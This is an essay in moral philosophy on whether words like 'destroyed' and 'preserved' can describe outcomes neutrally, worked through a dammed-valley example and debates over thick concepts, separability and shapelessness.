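# Whether Destruction and Preservation Can Be Described Neutrally

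## What it would take to describe an outcome neutrally

A neutral description states what happened, or what might happen, without judging it good or bad. Philosophers have argued about how far this is possible since at least David Hume in the eighteenth century, and the words "destroy" and "preserve" are a hard case. Someone who says that a dam destroyed a village seems both to report a fact about houses and people and to criticize the dam. Historians face the same difficulty when they write about the end of a culture, as do ecologists writing about the loss of a species and people comparing futures in which advanced AI systems keep, end or replace parts of human life.

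### One valley, three descriptions

Suppose a water company dams a river and floods the valley behind it. A village with a stone church stood on the valley floor, next to a wetland. The villagers move together to new houses four kilometres away and keep the village's name. The company digs a marsh in the next valley to make up for the wetland. A surveyor who visited the valley before and after could record the change as an inventory.

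| In the valley | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 300 | 0 |
| Houses above water | 90 | 0 |
| Wetland | 40 hectares | 0 hectares |
| Open water | 2 hectares | 500 hectares |
| People who drink the valley's water | 300 | 200,000 |

A villager might write instead that the dam destroyed the village and the wetland. An engineer might write that the company converted a farming valley into a reservoir. All three accounts get the facts right, but a reader who saw only one would probably form an opinion of the dam that depended on which one it was.

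The villager and the engineer need not be contradicting each other. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) describes the destruction of such weapons as a process that converts chemicals, "in an essentially irreversible way", into a form unsuitable for making them. Destruction in this sense is a kind of conversion. For weapons factories, however, officials treated destruction and conversion as separate categories. According to NACWC, India's national authority for the chemical weapons treaty, 14 states declared 97 production facilities, of which 74 were listed as "destroyed" and 23 as converted to peaceful purposes. Which word fits seems to depend on what the describer is considering. For example, a nerve agent that no one can turn back into a weapon no longer exists as a weapon, although all its atoms remain.

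### Neutral in wording, in selection and in application

The surveyor's inventory is neutral in wording, meaning that it expresses no approval or disapproval. "The population fell to zero" expresses neither. But the inventory may not be neutral in selection, which requires that no judgment about what matters affected which facts were included. Somebody decided to count the population, and the table has no row for the graves in the churchyard or the pebbles in the stream. Most readers would notice that the graves were missing but not the pebbles, which suggests that some idea of what matters guided the choice of rows.

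A selection can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. In *Social Science as Critique*, Bhaskar discusses Isaiah Berlin's example of four true accounts of what happened in Germany under Nazi rule: the country was depopulated, millions of people died, millions of people were killed, and millions of people were massacred. A listener told only that people died would normally presume that nobody killed them, and "killed" leaves out that the deaths belonged to a single organised campaign. Bhaskar concludes that the most evaluative of the four sentences is also the most accurate. He is right about these four, but it does not follow that accuracy requires the evaluative word. "Officials organised a campaign in which they killed millions of people" includes the missing facts without using "massacre", though a writer may not always be able to find such a substitute. The surveyor's line about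 the population omits the cause, as "depopulated" does, and would be just as true if the villagers had drowned.

Some social scientists have drawn a much stronger conclusion from the fact of selection. In *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics* (2006), Mongin discusses the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who held that a disinterested social science is logically impossible, partly because researchers' interests direct their concepts and questions. Mongin replies that an economist can study income inequality in France without feeling that the French distribution is good or bad. If Myrdal meant only that she must find the subject worth studying, he was right, but the same is true of a physicist, and it doesn't change what her words mean. A surveyor's interest in a dam, likewise, doesn't change the meaning of "tons of cement". This seems a good answer to the charge that selection makes all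 wording evaluative. It is less help to the reader of the inventory, who must judge the dam from the rows the surveyor picked.

Even a scientific measure can bias which facts a description includes. Elliott argues in *Framing conservation* that the concept of biodiversity, like many scientific concepts, tends to support some ethical or social values over others. A surveyor who counts the wetland's species gives weight to a rare moss that she would leave out if she reported only how much water the wetland filtered.

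Elliott calls such concepts "value-laden". *Value laden*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, uses the term more strictly. In this sense, a category is value-laden when no one could apply it reliably without knowing a good deal about what people want. The entry's main example is an AI system asked to cure cancer without causing any important side effects. A 5% rise in a patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone probably matters little, but a 5% rise in serotonin that changes the patient's emotional state matters a lot. Even a system that knew all of biochemistry could not work out from that alone which change people regard as important.

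A description is neutral in application when one can tell what it applies to without relying on any evaluation. "The flooding left the important features of the valley in place" fails this test because one has to judge which features are important, even though the sentence neither praises nor blames anything. An engineer may be thinking of the slopes and the river, and a villager of the church.

Conversely, a description can be neutral in application but not in wording. A speaker who uses an ethnic slur for Germans expresses contempt, but a listener who feels no contempt can still tell whom he means. R. M. Hare, whose argument appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, relied on such cases, pointing out that someone who rejects the attitude can say "German" and pick out the same people. Similarly, if a surveyor drew a hundred plots of land by lot and marked each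 one "ruined" or "spared", her choice of plots would involve no evaluation, but her wording would still show what she thought of their condition.

### Facts, oughts and the words in between

These distinctions build on an older one between how things are and how they ought to be. "Water covers the village" is an is-statement, and "the company ought not to have built the dam" is an ought-statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains Hume's Law as the principle that no one can derive an ought from an is alone. To get from the first statement to the second, a critic of the dam needs another premise, such as that companies ought not to flood people's homes. Hume's Law leaves open whether values are a special kind of fact.

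Philosophers also sort evaluative words by how much they describe. A thin term has little or no descriptive content, so a listener who hears that a dam is bad learns almost nothing else about it. A thick term seems to combine an evaluation with substantial description. Calling an eviction cruel condemns it and also indicates that people suffered. "Murder" is a thick term, but "killing" is not. Bernard Williams introduced the label "thick" in 1985, though Hare had drawn much the same distinction in 1952.

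Thick terms make it hard to say whether a sentence is a value judgement. Mongin imagines asking economists which claims are value judgements. He expects nearly all to include the claim that a more equal distribution of income is more just, and few to include a comparison between Gini coefficients, a standard measure of inequality. He expects them to split on the claim that people with less than $5 a day live in poverty. He thinks "poverty" is a thick term. Two economists can agree that a family has enough food, basic schooling and health care, and nothing more, and still disagree about whether the family is poor, because they disagree about how bad it is to have only that much. A panel would probably also split on whether "The dam destroyed the village" is a value judgement.

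Words like "rude" also challenge Hume's Law. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude. Calling it rude condemns it, so a condemnation seems to follow from a plain description, which Hume's Law rules out. A common reply, modelled on Hare's, is that the same steps would lead from "this is an overt sexual display" to "this is lewd", and then to "this is bad in a certain way". Many people accept the first statement and reject the last without inconsistency. The reply may not be decisive, since, as Foot had pointed out, a prune is still a prune even if someone refuses to use the word and insists on "dried plum".

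The valley raises Foot's problem again. Someone who accepts that the houses lie under thirty metres of water, and that nobody will ever live in them again, seems bound to accept that the dam destroyed the village. If "destroyed" expresses condemnation, then a condemnation follows from a water level and a forecast. Anyone who finds that absurd has to say either that the word does not express condemnation or that the facts about the water are not enough to show that the dam destroyed the village.

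Which of these is right depends partly on the word's extension, which is everything the word applies to (for "wetland", every wetland there is). People can also easily disagree about a loss because they use different baselines, the states with which they compare the outcome. The dam caused a loss of forty hectares of wetland if the baseline is last year's valley, but no loss if the baseline is the valley after the draining that farmers were about to do anyway. The inventory's "before" column is also a baseline, and a reader can easily overlook that someone chose it.

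### Using an evaluation and reporting one

The surveyor could add "The villagers think that the flooding was a crime" to her inventory without calling it a crime herself. The sentence is a claim about the villagers, and she could check it by asking them. Mongin traces the distinction between making a value judgement and studying one to Max Weber, and its use in economics to Lionel Robbins. Robbins's example was that an economist can investigate consumers' preference for pork without holding that it is good or bad to eat it. Mongin compares this to an actor speaking Hamlet's lines without making Hamlet's judgements. On his account, an economist makes a value judgement only when the statement contains an evaluative predicate and the economist sincerely asserts it. An evaluative word alone is therefore poor evidence that the writer has made a value judgement.

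A cautious writer could attribute every "destroyed" to somebody else, but this works less well for groups than for single people. Three hundred villagers will not all think the same, so a surveyor who writes "the village saw the dam as destruction" leaves some of them out. Mongin raises this difficulty against Weber, who wanted social scientists to build a consistent picture of the typical trade unionist's values without endorsing any of them. Logic can show that a set of judgements is inconsistent but not which one to drop, and Mongin suspects that researchers may keep the values they share. Attribution also doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether the village is gone, since it reports only who believes that it is.

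### Why "destroy" and "preserve" are harder than "cruel"

People who call an act cruel nearly always mean it as a criticism. People who reject the values behind other thick terms tend to avoid them or put them in scare quotes, as an atheist might with "blasphemous". But nobody needs scare quotes to say that a surgeon destroyed a tumour. The full title of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* names the destruction of chemical weapons among the treaty's subjects, with no hint of regret. "Preserve" can also express criticism, as when a historian writes that a peace settlement preserved an injustice.

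Such uses suggest, but do not prove, that the words carry no evaluation of their own and that listeners approve or disapprove based on what the speaker says was destroyed or preserved. A person can call something a good knife without approving of what its owner does with it. Similarly, someone who is glad that a state destroyed its nerve gas might still be implying that the gas was good as a weapon and is now useless.

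Even if both words are neutral in wording, deciding when to apply them may still take an evaluation. The OPCW's description of destruction is workable because it names the property that must be removed, suitability for making chemical weapons. Nobody has named the equivalent property for the valley. The walls of the church may still be standing on the lake bed, the villagers still live side by side under the old name, and there is a new marsh over the hill. Whether the dam ended the village, moved it or replaced it depends on what has to continue for it to be the same village. "Preserve" raises the same difficulty. The entry on *value laden* considers a computer simulation of a human brain, which could never match the original exactly because the brain is almost certainly a chaotic system. Somebody therefore has to decide which differences are small enough to ignore, and the entry treats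 that threshold as value-laden.

### The positions and the disputed questions

Separability is the claim that a thick term's meaning divides into a descriptive part and an evaluative part, so that a writer could keep the first and drop the second. Opponents deny this, often because they think the things a thick term applies to share no pattern that anyone could state without evaluating. Others hold that the meanings of "destroy" and "preserve" are not evaluative, and that any judgement comes from how people use the words. A more technical proposal is to measure destruction, for example by how easily people could restore the earlier state of the world. Another view is that things count as destroyed or preserved only relative to someone's interests, so the villager and the engineer could both be right. A practical recommendation, which Mongin finds typical of Myrdal, is that describers should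 state their evaluations as clearly and completely as they can.

People disagree on two questions whichever of these views they start from. The first is whether saying that the village "still exists" in its new houses is a value judgement. The second is whether replacing something with an equally good thing is a loss. Replacing the wetland, for example, might be a loss even if the new marsh turned out to be just as rich.

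## The view that the evaluation can be separated from the description

If separability is correct, a writer who wants a neutral account of the valley could remove the criticism from the villager's sentence, "The dam destroyed the village", and keep the rest. How useful the rest would be depends on which parts of the meaning of "destroyed" are descriptive and which are evaluative, and philosophers who accept separability have drawn that line in different places for thick terms.

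### Hare's two-part analysis

Hare's division is the simplest. In *From Thick to Thin*, Elstein and Hurka (2009) attribute it both to him and to C. L. Stevenson, who also thought that moral language mainly expresses attitudes. On this view, someone who applies a thick term to a thing means that it has certain descriptive properties and that it is good or bad for having them. The list of properties is complete, so it alone determines what the term applies to. The evaluation adds only the speaker's approval or disapproval.

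An analysis of "destroyed" on this pattern might run:

*"x was destroyed" means: x has lost properties A, B and C, and it is bad that x lost them.*

For a village, the properties might be houses that people can enter, streets they can walk along and at least one resident. The villager and the engineer could check all three and get the same answers. An engineer who refuses to say "destroyed" rejects only the clause about badness, and he can still report that the village has lost all three properties. His report is neutral in wording and application.

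The analysis is attractive mainly because people who disagree about whether an event was bad often agree about what happened. Hare (1952) makes a similar division when he discusses decisions in *The Language of Morals*. Someone who decides not to say something because it is false relies on a principle, such as never saying what is false, and on knowing that the statement is false. Another person could know this and make the statement anyway because he rejects the principle. Likewise, two councillors could agree that a dam would put ninety houses under water but vote differently because only one thinks that companies must not flood people's homes.

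Hare's example concerns choices, and it doesn't follow that every thick term has a neutral equivalent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare admitted such equivalents rarely exist for the standard thick terms but thought they were always possible, since a speaker can improvise one with scare quotes or a certain tone of voice. One worry is that nobody could understand the improvised word without already understanding the ordinary one. Hare thought an outsider could notice how the things a community called chaste resembled each other and predict what it would call chaste next. Philosophers who accept shapelessness deny that the outsider would find any such resemblance without evaluating.

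"Destroyed" presents a more immediate problem for the two-part analysis, because the clause about badness is false when a surgeon destroys a tumour. A defender could limit the analysis to uses that express criticism, or could drop the clause, but dropping it would make "destroyed" a descriptive word with no evaluation to separate.

### Nagel on characterizing and appraising

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), the philosopher Ernest Nagel distinguished two kinds of judgement rather than two parts of a word's meaning. He was answering critics who thought that fact and value were inseparable in the study of human behaviour. One critic he quotes imagined a strictly factual account of a concentration camp that never mentioned cruelty, and called it a bitter satire. Nagel conceded that people who use words like "cruel" and "mercenary" usually express disapproval, and that the factual and evaluative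 parts of a statement are often hard to tell apart. But he saw no good reason to think that they can't be told apart, because people use "value judgement" for two different things.

Nagel's example is anaemia. An anaemic animal has fewer red blood cells than normal, and so is less able to keep its temperature constant. A physiologist decides whether an animal is anaemic by comparing it with a standard, and she may conclude that it is anaemic only to a certain degree. Nagel calls this a characterizing judgement. It may be hard to make, since the normal number of cells is vague and varies with the animal's age and altitude, but it doesn't imply that anaemia is good or bad. If the physiologist adds that the animal's condition is undesirable, she makes an appraising judgement. She can make the first judgement without the second, but she can't consistently deplore the animal's anaemia unless she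 can first establish that it is anaemic.

Nagel also pointed out that natural scientists mix description with evaluation. A physicist who calls a clock inaccurate or a pump inefficient is both describing it and expressing disapproval of it, but few people would conclude from this that physics cannot be neutral.

Suppose the new lake had covered only part of the wetland, and an ecologist reported that the wetland was "80 per cent destroyed". As a characterizing judgement, this could mean that 32 of its 40 hectares are now under the lake. The engineer can check that on a map and accept it while thinking the loss doesn't matter. This seems close to what a neutral describer wants, since readers learn how far the change has gone and can decide for themselves whether they mind.

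The figure depends on the standard, however. If 90 of the wetland's 100 plant species still grow on the remaining eight hectares, the wetland is 10 per cent destroyed when measured by species. But if those eight hectares are too narrow a strip to filter any of the river's water, it is 100 per cent destroyed as a filter. The physiologist knows to count red blood cells, but the meaning of "destroyed" does not determine whether the ecologist should count hectares, species or litres.

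One remedy is to state the standard in the sentence itself. Holroyd (2023), in *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, recommends that scientists state their findings conditionally. In his example, an economist who finds that people's class correlates with how much they save should report that the correlation holds if "class" means the class people say they belong to. A colleague who defines class by occupation is then less likely to misuse her result and can test whether it also holds on his definition. The ecologist could similarly write, "If 'destroyed' means 'under the lake', the wetland is 80 per cent destroyed."

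Critics of this practice worry that the definitions will never end. The ecologist would have to define the edge of a wetland that spreads every winter, and her definition might contain further disputed terms. Holroyd replies that a scientist who can't remove every disputed definition still gains by removing the one in her main finding, just as laws against theft are worth having even though they don't prevent every theft.

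He doubts, though, that conditionals make science free of values, as Nagel had hoped they would. The economist chose her definition partly because it was easy to measure and partly because she wanted to respect how people classify themselves, and both reasons still affect which result she reports. An ecologist who measures hectares because maps are cheap, or species because she cares about rare mosses, is in the same position. If she states her standard, her characterizing judgement is worded and applied neutrally, but her choice of standard is not neutral. Stating the standard is still a considerable gain, because a reader who cares about moss can see at once that a figure for hectares doesn't measure it.

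### Blackburn and Gibbard

Simon Blackburn used the two-part pattern in 1984, and he later offered a moral reason for keeping evaluation and description apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of men who call adult women "cute". On his account, they are responding with admiration or desire to an infantile and unthreatening appearance. Blackburn thinks a critic needs to identify that appearance and then ask whether it deserves admiration, which she couldn't do if description and evaluation were inseparable. Similarly, when people say that farmers "reclaimed" a wetland, someone who thinks the farmers did harm needs a way to say that they drained a marsh without praising them.

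This argument probably proves less than Blackburn wanted. His opponents can agree that "cute" implies an unthreatening appearance, as long as that isn't all it describes. The critic can then say that nothing about such an appearance makes admiration appropriate. She and the men need to share some description, but it doesn't have to apply to exactly the women they call cute.

By 1992 Blackburn was arguing that most supposed thick terms have no particular evaluation in their meaning. Calling someone "frugal" is often praise, but it is a criticism when said of a dinner host. On this view, the evaluation is easy to separate because the word's meaning is purely descriptive. Pekka Väyrynen has since developed a similar account, on which the evaluation comes from how people use a word.

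Allan Gibbard, also writing in 1992, kept the evaluation in the meaning but gave up the complete list of properties. On his analysis, to call an act "lewd" is to say that it went beyond certain limits on sexual display, and that doing so warrants a special feeling of shock and censure. The reference to sexual display is descriptive, and it rules out calling a wife-beater or an arrogant professor lewd on those grounds alone. But the word doesn't specify the limits, so speakers have to work them out by deciding which displays warrant the feeling. For Gibbard, such a judgement expresses acceptance of a norm and doesn't state a truth.

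A similar analysis would take "destroyed" to mean that a change to a thing went beyond certain limits, and that changes beyond those limits warrant a special kind of regret. This analysis would not be neutral in wording or application, because a person would need a view about when to feel regret before she could tell what had been destroyed.

### Elstein and Hurka's partly open description

Elstein and Hurka adopt Gibbard's central idea without his theory of feelings and norms. They also reject the assumption that only people who think moral judgements express attitudes can accept separability. Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore thought moral judgements state truths, yet both analysed thick terms into thin ones plus description.

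Their first plan leaves the description partly open, so that it names a general type of property without listing the particular properties that count. They illustrate it with "distributively just", which they analyse roughly as follows:

*x is good; x has certain properties, which the word leaves unspecified, of a type that distributions have simply as distributions; and those properties make any distribution that has them good.*

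The analysis restricts what a speaker can call "just". Someone who applies the word to a generous act towards a stranger misuses it, since the act isn't a distribution. But the analysis allows one person to hold that equal distributions are just and another to hold that just distributions match people's merits. On the two-part pattern, these two people would have different lists of properties and so would be using different concepts. Elstein and Hurka think that the two are plainly disagreeing about whether a single concept applies, and they use their analysis to explain how.

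The plan also works for words that involve a threshold, such as "selfish". On a strictly impartial view, it is selfish to choose 10 units of happiness for oneself over 11 for someone else. On a view that lets people favour themselves to some extent, that choice isn't selfish, but choosing 10 over 1,000 is. The word's meaning fixes what speakers assess, which is how far someone puts her own happiness first, but speakers judge for themselves how far is too far.

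A version for "destroyed" might be:

*What happened to x is bad; the change has certain properties, which the word leaves unspecified, of a type that changes have by breaking up a thing or stopping it from working; and those properties make any change that has them bad.*

This seems to explain the quarrel in the valley better than the two-part version does. The villager thinks that putting people's homes permanently out of use is enough to make a change bad. The engineer thinks that only scattering the community would be enough, and the villagers moved together. They disagree about whether the dam destroyed the village, but both understand the word. Someone who says the company destroyed the village by sending it a rude letter has misunderstood it, unless the letter somehow broke the village up.

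However, if a neutral writer removes the evaluation, she is left with "something broke up part of x or stopped part of it from working". This is neutral in wording and fairly neutral in application, but it applies to far too many cases. It is true of a village submerged under a lake, but also of a village whose council pulled down one barn.

Jonathan Dancy, who rejects separability, objected to Gibbard's version of this idea. He argued that any amount of descriptive meaning could be the whole meaning of some word, so the descriptive part of a thick term must be able to stand alone as a neutral concept. Elstein and Hurka agree that it can. The descriptive part of "distributively just" picks out all distributions, but the term applies only to the just ones. They think Dancy has assumed that if the description helps determine what a term applies to, it must determine this completely. Their reply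 is convincing, but it confirms that the neutral concept cannot replace the original term.

### An evaluation inside the description

Elstein and Hurka don't think that a partly open description is enough for words like "courageous". The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous to stand against the Persian army, but a man who resists a robber demanding "a nickel or your life" is foolhardy. Both accept a risk of death, so the difference must lie in what they risk it for. Their second plan therefore puts another evaluation inside the description. They analyse "x is courageous" roughly as:

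*x is good; in doing x, someone accepts harm or the risk of it to achieve goods that outweigh the harm; and this makes any such act good.*

The opening "good" is about the act, while "goods" is about its aims. To call an act courageous, a person has to judge those aims, which she can do without having any view about courage. Similarly, someone who sticks to collecting beer mats while the Nazis take power around him doesn't show integrity, because his goal isn't important enough.

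Elstein and Hurka use the same device to answer an objection from Hilary Putnam, who argued that no description could capture "cruel". A surgeon who operated before anaesthetics caused terrible pain without being cruel, while someone who corrupts a young person to keep her from developing a great talent may be very cruel without causing any obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka reply that cruelty involves causing something bad because one wants it or is indifferent to it. The surgeon neither wanted the pain for its own sake nor was indifferent to it, and the loss of a great talent is bad even if it isn't painful.

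For "destroyed", an analysis of this kind might run:

*It is bad that x changed as it did; the change took from x, beyond easy repair, most of what was good about it; and this makes any such change bad.*

The tumour is also a problem for this version, but one that is easier to fix. A writer could drop both clauses about badness and keep "the change took from x, beyond easy repair, most of what made it good as the kind of thing it was". This wording fits the OPCW's use of "destruction", since a destroyed nerve agent has lost what made it good as a weapon. It fits tumours less well, because few people have a view about what makes a tumour good as a tumour.

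The shortened version is neutral in wording but not in application, because anyone applying it to the valley has to decide what made the village good as a village. If it was the church and the graves, the dam destroyed the village, but if it was three hundred people living as neighbours, the dam may not have destroyed it.

Elstein and Hurka think that many words need both plans at once, and "destroyed" is probably one of them. People who agreed about what was good in the village could still disagree about whether those things had to disappear altogether, or only from the valley, for the village to count as destroyed, and the word's meaning doesn't seem to settle this.

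### What happens to neutrality in application

Many philosophers reject separability because they think nobody can tell what an interesting thick term applies to without making evaluations. Elstein and Hurka accept the premise but deny that the conclusion follows. On their view, the meaning of "courageous" may divide cleanly into "good" and some description even though a person needs both parts to work out which acts are courageous. This defense of separability is less useful than Hare's to someone who wants to write neutrally, because a writer who discards the whole evaluation no longer knows what the word applies to, whereas on Hare's analysis she still would.

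They reply that separability doesn't require neutrality in application, and they don't try to restore it. On their account, the missing evaluations are all thin ones, about which goals are good or how much self-preference is wrong, and people can make and discuss these without using the thick term. They also distinguish a term's intended extension, which depends on what its users believe to be good, from its actual extension, which depends on what is good. So a surveyor could learn that the villagers regard the church and the graves as the best things about their village, and correctly predict that they will call the flooding destruction, without sharing their opinion. But to say whether the dam really did destroy the village, she has to decide what was good about it.

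An opponent could object that the thin judgements aren't independent, because people may know that a goal is good in the way that matters for integrity only because they already recognise that sticking to it shows integrity. Elstein and Hurka find this hard to believe, since it would allow someone to know that a goal was worth dying for and still wonder whether it was worth sticking to despite distractions. They think the goodness of the goal explains the integrity of the person who sticks to it, even if people sometimes notice the integrity first. The village example seems to support them, because its residents could value living side by side long before anyone proposed a dam. Still, Elstein and Hurka say they have only answered one popular argument against separability and have not made a positive case for it.

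They may also have conceded too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* points out that the meanings of many descriptive words don't fix their extensions either. Whether an experience counts as painful can depend on its intensity and duration, and on how much weight each has in the context. Nobody concludes that "painful" must contain a hidden evaluation. "Destroyed" could work in the same way, with hectares, species and filtered water in place of intensity and duration. In an insurance claim for flooded land, the policy might count only hectares, and the assessor could apply the word without deciding what was good about the wetland. In a public argument about the dam there is no such policy, and people are likely to choose the measure that reflects what they care about.

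## The view that the evaluation cannot be separated

Elstein and Hurka accept that people need evaluations to tell which acts are courageous, but still think the meaning of "courageous" divides into parts. Philosophers who reject separability think that a writer who removes the criticism from "The dam destroyed the village" has no neutral report left, because the things people call destroyed share nothing she could describe without evaluating them.

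### McDowell's outsider

The best-known argument for this view comes from John McDowell's "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). McDowell was replying to Hare and J. L. Mackie, who he thought treated values as something people project onto a world that contains none.

1. Suppose that using a word such as "courageous" involves two separate things: noticing a feature that acts have regardless of what anyone values, and taking an attitude towards that feature.
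2. Then the feature alone determines which acts the word applies to.
3. So an outsider with no idea why a community admires those acts could learn to recognise the feature and apply the word to new acts as the community does.
4. No outsider could do this.
5. So using the word does not involve two separate things of this kind.

Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, argues that the outsider would fail. Suppose she decides that "courageous" means showing strength and determination in the face of conflict. A man who wants to read in a room full of crying babies might show strength and determination by slapping each baby until it stopped crying, but nobody would call him courageous. The outsider could add that the act must not be foolish or degrading, but then she would be using an evaluation to define the word.

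An outsider doesn't have to share the community's values, though. Bernard Williams, who accepted the argument, thought that an anthropologist must at least "grasp imaginatively" the evaluative point of a word like "chaste". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means imagining that she accepts that point while predicting how people will use the word. A surveyor who thinks it silly to mind about old graves could do the same with the villagers' use of "ruined". Her report of what they would call ruined could be neutral in wording but not in application, because she would be relying on the villagers' evaluations to make it.

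Williams also thought people could know that a thick term applied to something even if outsiders had no way to say the same thing. Allan Gibbard imagined a tribe that uses the word "gopa" for killing an outsider in the face of danger, and that glories in such acts. In Williams's view, a visitor who denies that such a killing was good has not denied that it was gopa, because the members of an unreflective society may never have asked whether "gopa" is a good way to judge actions. His critics reply that if "gopa" implies "good", the visitor has contradicted the tribe. If Williams is right, a community's report of a loss might be true even if the surveyor's vocabulary has no equivalent for it.

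He contrasted such knowledge with science, which he hoped could describe the world from no particular perspective. Hilary Putnam, who held that fact and value are entangled, rejected the contrast, as did McDowell, and both thought that science depends on a perspective too. If they are right, the surveyor couldn't escape the problem by reporting only chemistry and water levels. But that wouldn't show that her perspective has to be moral, and a reader who doesn't care about the valley can still check a water level.

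### What a burnt archive and a dead language have in common

McDowell explains the outsider's failure by shapelessness, the claim that the things an evaluative word applies to share no pattern that anyone could state without evaluating. Margaret Little illustrates this with examples of cruelty, which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, but a doctor who causes pain by putting a needle into a patient's spine is not being cruel. The description "causing pain" wrongly includes the doctor, and "meaning to cause pain" leaves out the forgotten invitation. Little thinks nobody can say what the cruel acts share without using the concept of cruelty.

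This is compatible with supervenience, a principle that most philosophers accept: two things cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some other way. If one flooded village is ruined and another is not, there must be some further difference between them, perhaps in the depth of the water. But as McDowell pointed out, supervenience doesn't require that all ruined things have something in common that a person could describe without calling them ruined.

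"Damage", "ruin" and "destroy" look like good candidates for shapelessness because they apply to such different things. Suppose a fire burns down an archive, farmers drain a wetland, and the last speaker of a language dies. Loss of material doesn't unite the three. The archive has lost its paper and the wetland its water, but the language may have lost nothing physical except one speaker, and dictionaries and recordings may survive. Loss of use fits all three, since nobody can read the documents, herons can't feed in the wetland, and no two people can hold a conversation in the language, but it also fits an archive that has closed for the holidays. Adding "permanently" excludes the closed archive, but the description still covers scaffolding that builders take down once a house is finished.

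A defender of shapelessness would expect every proposal to fail in this way, because the loss of something worth having is what unites the three cases. This seems right for "damage" and "ruin". A sculptor finishing a statue and a vandal attacking it can each knock off a kilogram of marble, but only the vandal damages it. The same rain can ruin a wedding and save a harvest. A describer could distinguish these cases without making her own evaluations by mentioning what the sculptor, the couple and the farmer wanted. Their wishes are facts about them, but she would still be relying on their evaluations.

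"Destroy" is less clear, because people destroy tumours and nerve gas that they don't think worth having. Perhaps the tumours, the nerve gas and the archive all lost the organisation that made them the kinds of things they were. That description is vague, but vague descriptions need not be evaluative. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, points out that "animal" may apply to different creatures because of very different physical features, yet they all share the non-evaluative feature of being animals. So the lack of a common ingredient in the archive, the wetland and the language doesn't show that "destroyed" is shapeless. Of the three words, it seems the most likely to have a non-evaluative pattern.

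### Whether anyone could learn a word without a pattern

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that moral words can't be shapeless. As *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) explains, they thought shapelessness violates the platitude that a word applies to things because of how those things are. The difficulty is clearest when someone learns a word. A child hears adults call a few dozen acts cruel, then applies "cruel" to acts nobody has discussed with her. If the acts have nothing in common that she can detect, it is hard to see what she learned from the first few dozen.

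A defender of shapelessness can answer that the acts do have something in common, their cruelty. Roberts calls this an evaluative shape. The child learns to see it as she comes to share the concerns of the people around her, so Croom thinks nobody can master moral words without a moral upbringing. This plausibly explains how children learn. But only shouts, tears and broken toys reach the child's eyes and ears, so her brain must somehow get from these to cruelty. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's supporters could say that whatever connects these sights and sounds to cruelty is the pattern, however complicated it is. Their opponents could accept that shouts and tears make a particular act cruel, and still deny that any general rule covers all the cases.

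It therefore matters a good deal how complicated a pattern may be. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* states the thesis strictly, as the claim that the things an evaluative word applies to have no real similarity that could, even in principle, be specified in independent, non-evaluative terms. If cruel acts shared a non-evaluative pattern too complex for any human to think or put into words, they would not be shapeless in this sense. An outsider might still fail to learn "cruel", but only because the pattern was too hard for her.

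Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the strict thesis. McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against it. The strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone defend explicitly is Simon Kirchin's, that for all we know, the evaluative is shapeless. Väyrynen agrees, but adds that for all we know, it is not shapeless.

His main objection would apply even if the thesis were true. It may be impossible to say what all pains in all creatures have in common without using the concept of pain, and the same may be true of beliefs. If so, "pain" and "belief" are shapeless relative to every description that leaves out psychology, but few people would conclude that calling something a belief praises or condemns it. An outsider who can't predict how people use "cruel" may lack the concept of cruelty, as someone could lack the concept of belief, so her failure doesn't show that the concept contains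 an evaluation.

Some people will think "pain" is a poor example, since pain is bad and the word may be evaluative. "Belief" avoids this problem, and the objection seems to me to succeed with that example alone. The objection also applies to the archive, the wetland and the language. Even if nobody can say what they share without using "destroyed" or a close synonym, "destroyed" could still be a purely descriptive word.

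### Evaluation that is neither praise nor blame

Roberts rejects the usual analyses that separate description from evaluation as accounts of irreducibly thick terms, but she thinks the argument about the outsider proves less than its supporters suppose. It works against Hare's analysis, on which a description alone determines what a word applies to, but not against Elstein and Hurka, who deny this, or against Simon Blackburn. Blackburn imagined people who despise fatness and say "fat" with a sneer. They might not sneer at the opera singer Luciano Pavarotti, because they admire him so much in other ways. An outsider who noticed that everyone they sneered at was fat would wrongly expect them to sneer at Pavarotti too, even though the description and the sneer are separate.

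Someone who thinks that a term is irreducibly thick, meaning that no analysis can separate its evaluation from its description, must therefore do more than claim that outsiders would fail. Roberts's example is "tactful". Someone who holds this view can allow that tactful acts usually have something to do with other people's feelings, but must deny that they share any exact non-evaluative pattern. Interrupting a speaker is usually tactless, though it can be tactful if it stops him from making an embarrassing blunder. A person has to evaluate each case to find out which features make an act tactful, because no rule could specify them in advance.

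Roberts must also hold that "tactful" evaluates an act without calling it good. Otherwise a defender of separability could analyse the word as "good" plus a loose description, and add that the features that make such acts good follow no pattern. For Roberts, a tactful act may be good, bad or neither, but calling it tactful still evaluates it. If "destroyed" worked like this, "The surgeon destroyed the tumour" could be an evaluation even though nobody regrets the loss, and the example would no longer show that the word is descriptive.

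But if an evaluation need not be positive or negative, it isn't obvious what makes it an evaluation. Roberts suggests looking at how disagreements end. People can often settle a dispute about a non-evaluative word by decree when they need an answer for some practical purpose. A court can also decree that an act was cruel, but this doesn't settle whether it was. On this test, whether "destroyed" is evaluative seems to depend on what is destroyed. If governments agreed on a purity level at which nerve gas counted as destroyed, they would have little left to argue about. If a court ruled that the dam had destroyed the village and awarded compensation, the villager and the engineer could still disagree as before.

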